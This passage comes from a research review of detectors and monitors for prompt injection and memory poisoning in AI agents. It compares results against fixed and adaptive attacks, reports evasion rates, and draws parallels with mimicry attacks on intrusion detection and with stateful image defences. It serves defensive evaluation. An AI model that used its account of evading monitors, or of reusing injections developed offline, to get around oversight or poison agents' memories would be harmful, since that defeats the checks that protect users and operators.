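Pulipaka and colleagues also tested a document scanner, in which an open-weight model reads a document before the assistant does and tries to find and remove malicious text. The best scanner, Gemma-4-26B, flagged at least 99.9% of the attacks and raised no false alarms. It located the start and end of the malicious text in 95.5% to 98.5% of cases, although rough matches counted. Two smaller Gemma models flagged between 67.5% and 88% of the attacks.

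All the attacks used to test the scanner came from 20 fixed templates, ten aimed at memory and ten general ones. The researchers report no results for the scanner against an attack adapted to it. They did not test their activation probes against an adapted attack either.

The study's best detection results therefore come from much easier tests than those its prompt defences faced. The scanner may hold up better than the prompts did, but these experiments don't show that it would. A test of the scanner should also include prompt injections aimed at the scanner itself.

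### Which detectors have faced adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences with attacks tailored to each one. Attack success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. Four of the 12 were detectors that read one input at a time. A search for attack texts that received each detector's score and verdict as feedback succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful texts did not look harmful out of context, so a detector could have caught them only by flagging many more harmless inputs. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem.

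None of the 12 was a monitor that follows a whole session or audits a memory store, so the results don't directly apply to such monitors. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) raises the same concern about systems that control an agent's actions instead of classifying text, arguing that current confidence in them is premature. It tests Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls, against adaptive attacks. Progent's developers had already published their own adaptive analysis, which is still unusual.

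The next table compares tests of detectors covered here. "Nothing" means that the published test used attacks fixed in advance.

| Detector | What the attacks adapted to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corll's peak plus accumulation | Nothing | 90.8% recall |
| Mishra and colleagues' session signals | Nothing; three preset changes | No test with feedback from the detector |
| Leong's tool-call patterns | Nothing | No measured evasion rate |
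| Pulipaka and colleagues' scanner and probes | Nothing | High detection on fixed attacks |
| AM-Sentry's write policies | Nothing | Attackers did not know the defence |
| MemPoison's combined defence | Nothing | 77% to 91% less corruption |
| Dong and colleagues' probes | The agent | AUROC of 0.992 and 0.999 |
| Buffer in CSTM-Bench | A different detector, the judge per session | 19 of 26 reworded attacks caught |
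| TurnGate | The monitored model, with new attempts after blocks | Attack success rose from 26% to nearly 68% in five rounds |
| Isak and Dressman's 20-message buffer | The buffer, in a simulation | Recall between 43% and 71% |
| PIGuard | The model and the detector | 71% attack success |
| MEMSAD | The detector | 80% to 100% evasion |
| Brown and colleagues' grouped sessions | The monitor's reviewing model | 82% of attempts caught |

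Two entries in the table are easy to misread. Mishra and colleagues call one of their tests "adaptive evasion", but it applies the same three changes to every attack, whatever the detector does. The missing retrieval trace in Leong's study results from how some frameworks deliver memories, and Leong explicitly distinguishes it from a measured evasion rate.

The rows aren't directly comparable because the attackers had different goals, budgets and access, but the near-perfect scores belong to detectors that nobody had targeted. The best result under direct attack is 82%, for Brown and colleagues' monitor. That figure covers only injections aimed at the reviewing model, so it isn't the monitor's recall for adapted attacks in general.

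### Earlier experience in security

Detectors in other fields have gone through the same cycle. In the 1990s, researchers built intrusion detectors that learned the normal sequences of system calls (a program's requests to the operating system) and flagged unusual ones. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) showed on a working system that an attacker who understood such a detector could disguise an intrusion as normal behaviour. An agent's tool calls are similar in this respect because many harmful tasks use the same operations as legitimate ones.

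Detecting attacks on image classifiers is a closer parallel to monitoring across sessions. An attacker who can only submit images and see the answers may need a long series of similar queries to find an image that fools the classifier. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner (2019) proposed keeping a history of queries and looking for such a series. They also presented a new class of attacks designed to evade this kind of defence.

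Later stateful defenses performed very well against existing attacks. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023), Ryan Feng and colleagues tested several of them with attacks adapted to them. Attack success rose from almost 0% to almost 100% on multiple image datasets. A record of earlier activity gave the defender more evidence, but the attacker could also take that record into account. The same could happen to a monitor that accumulates evidence of an attack over turns or sessions, although text and images differ too much for these results to predict the size of the effect.

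Images also differ from text in how well automated attacks work. Nasr and colleagues note that simple programs broke image defences more reliably than people could, but people still had the advantage against language models. On a selected set of their scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. A failed automated search is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a text detector than for an image detector, at least with the search methods of 2025.

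### Whether a beatable detector is worth having

A detector can be useful without stopping every attacker, because it can make attacks take more effort. Nasr and colleagues accept this, describing detectors as a "useful—but limited" part of a defence that can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attempts. Some automated attacks already take a lot of computation. One well-known method makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to optimise a passage of 20 tokens. According to *PIPETTE*, other searches take hundreds of agent runs for each task.

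Failed attempts can also expose the attacker. If a detector has 90% recall and attempts are independent, an attacker would trigger nine alarms on average before one attack got through. An operator who investigates those alarms might block the account or remove the malicious document before that happens. This makes an imperfect detector useful, provided that someone responds to the alarms and the monitor can link the attempts.

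The argument is weaker when attackers can practise elsewhere. Pulipaka and colleagues developed their attack on other models, in a search of about 200 rounds, and then reused it on hundreds of new documents. None of the failed attempts from that search reached the six assistants they tested. Reuse also spreads the development effort over many targets, so an attack that is hard to develop may still take little effort per victim.

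Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day. That is a sensible standard for a claim of robustness, but a detector that fails it may still be worth running. They deliberately gave their attackers large computing budgets and did not study how hard each defence was to break. The attackers' success rates therefore show that the detectors can fail, but not how many real attackers would make the effort.

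A more useful test would report attack success after each attempt, along with the cost and the number of alarms. The TurnGate experiment does part of this by reporting results over five rounds. Those results suggest that the monitor delayed many attacks but did not stop them.

Adaptation also makes each alarm less likely to be genuine. Suppose one session in a hundred is an attack, and a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. About 48% of its alarms are genuine. If attackers adapt and recall falls to 30%, only about 23% are genuine. Analysts still review the same number of false alarms but catch a third as many attacks.

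The value of a detector depends on who is attacking and how much harm a single success would do. The companies that Microsoft found planting recommendations in assistants' memories often used free, ready-made tools, and a simple detector could stop many such attempts. An attacker trying to redirect a large payment has much more reason to keep trying and needs to succeed only once. For such actions, an operator would need a control that still works when the detector misses the attack, such as requiring the user to confirm any new account number.
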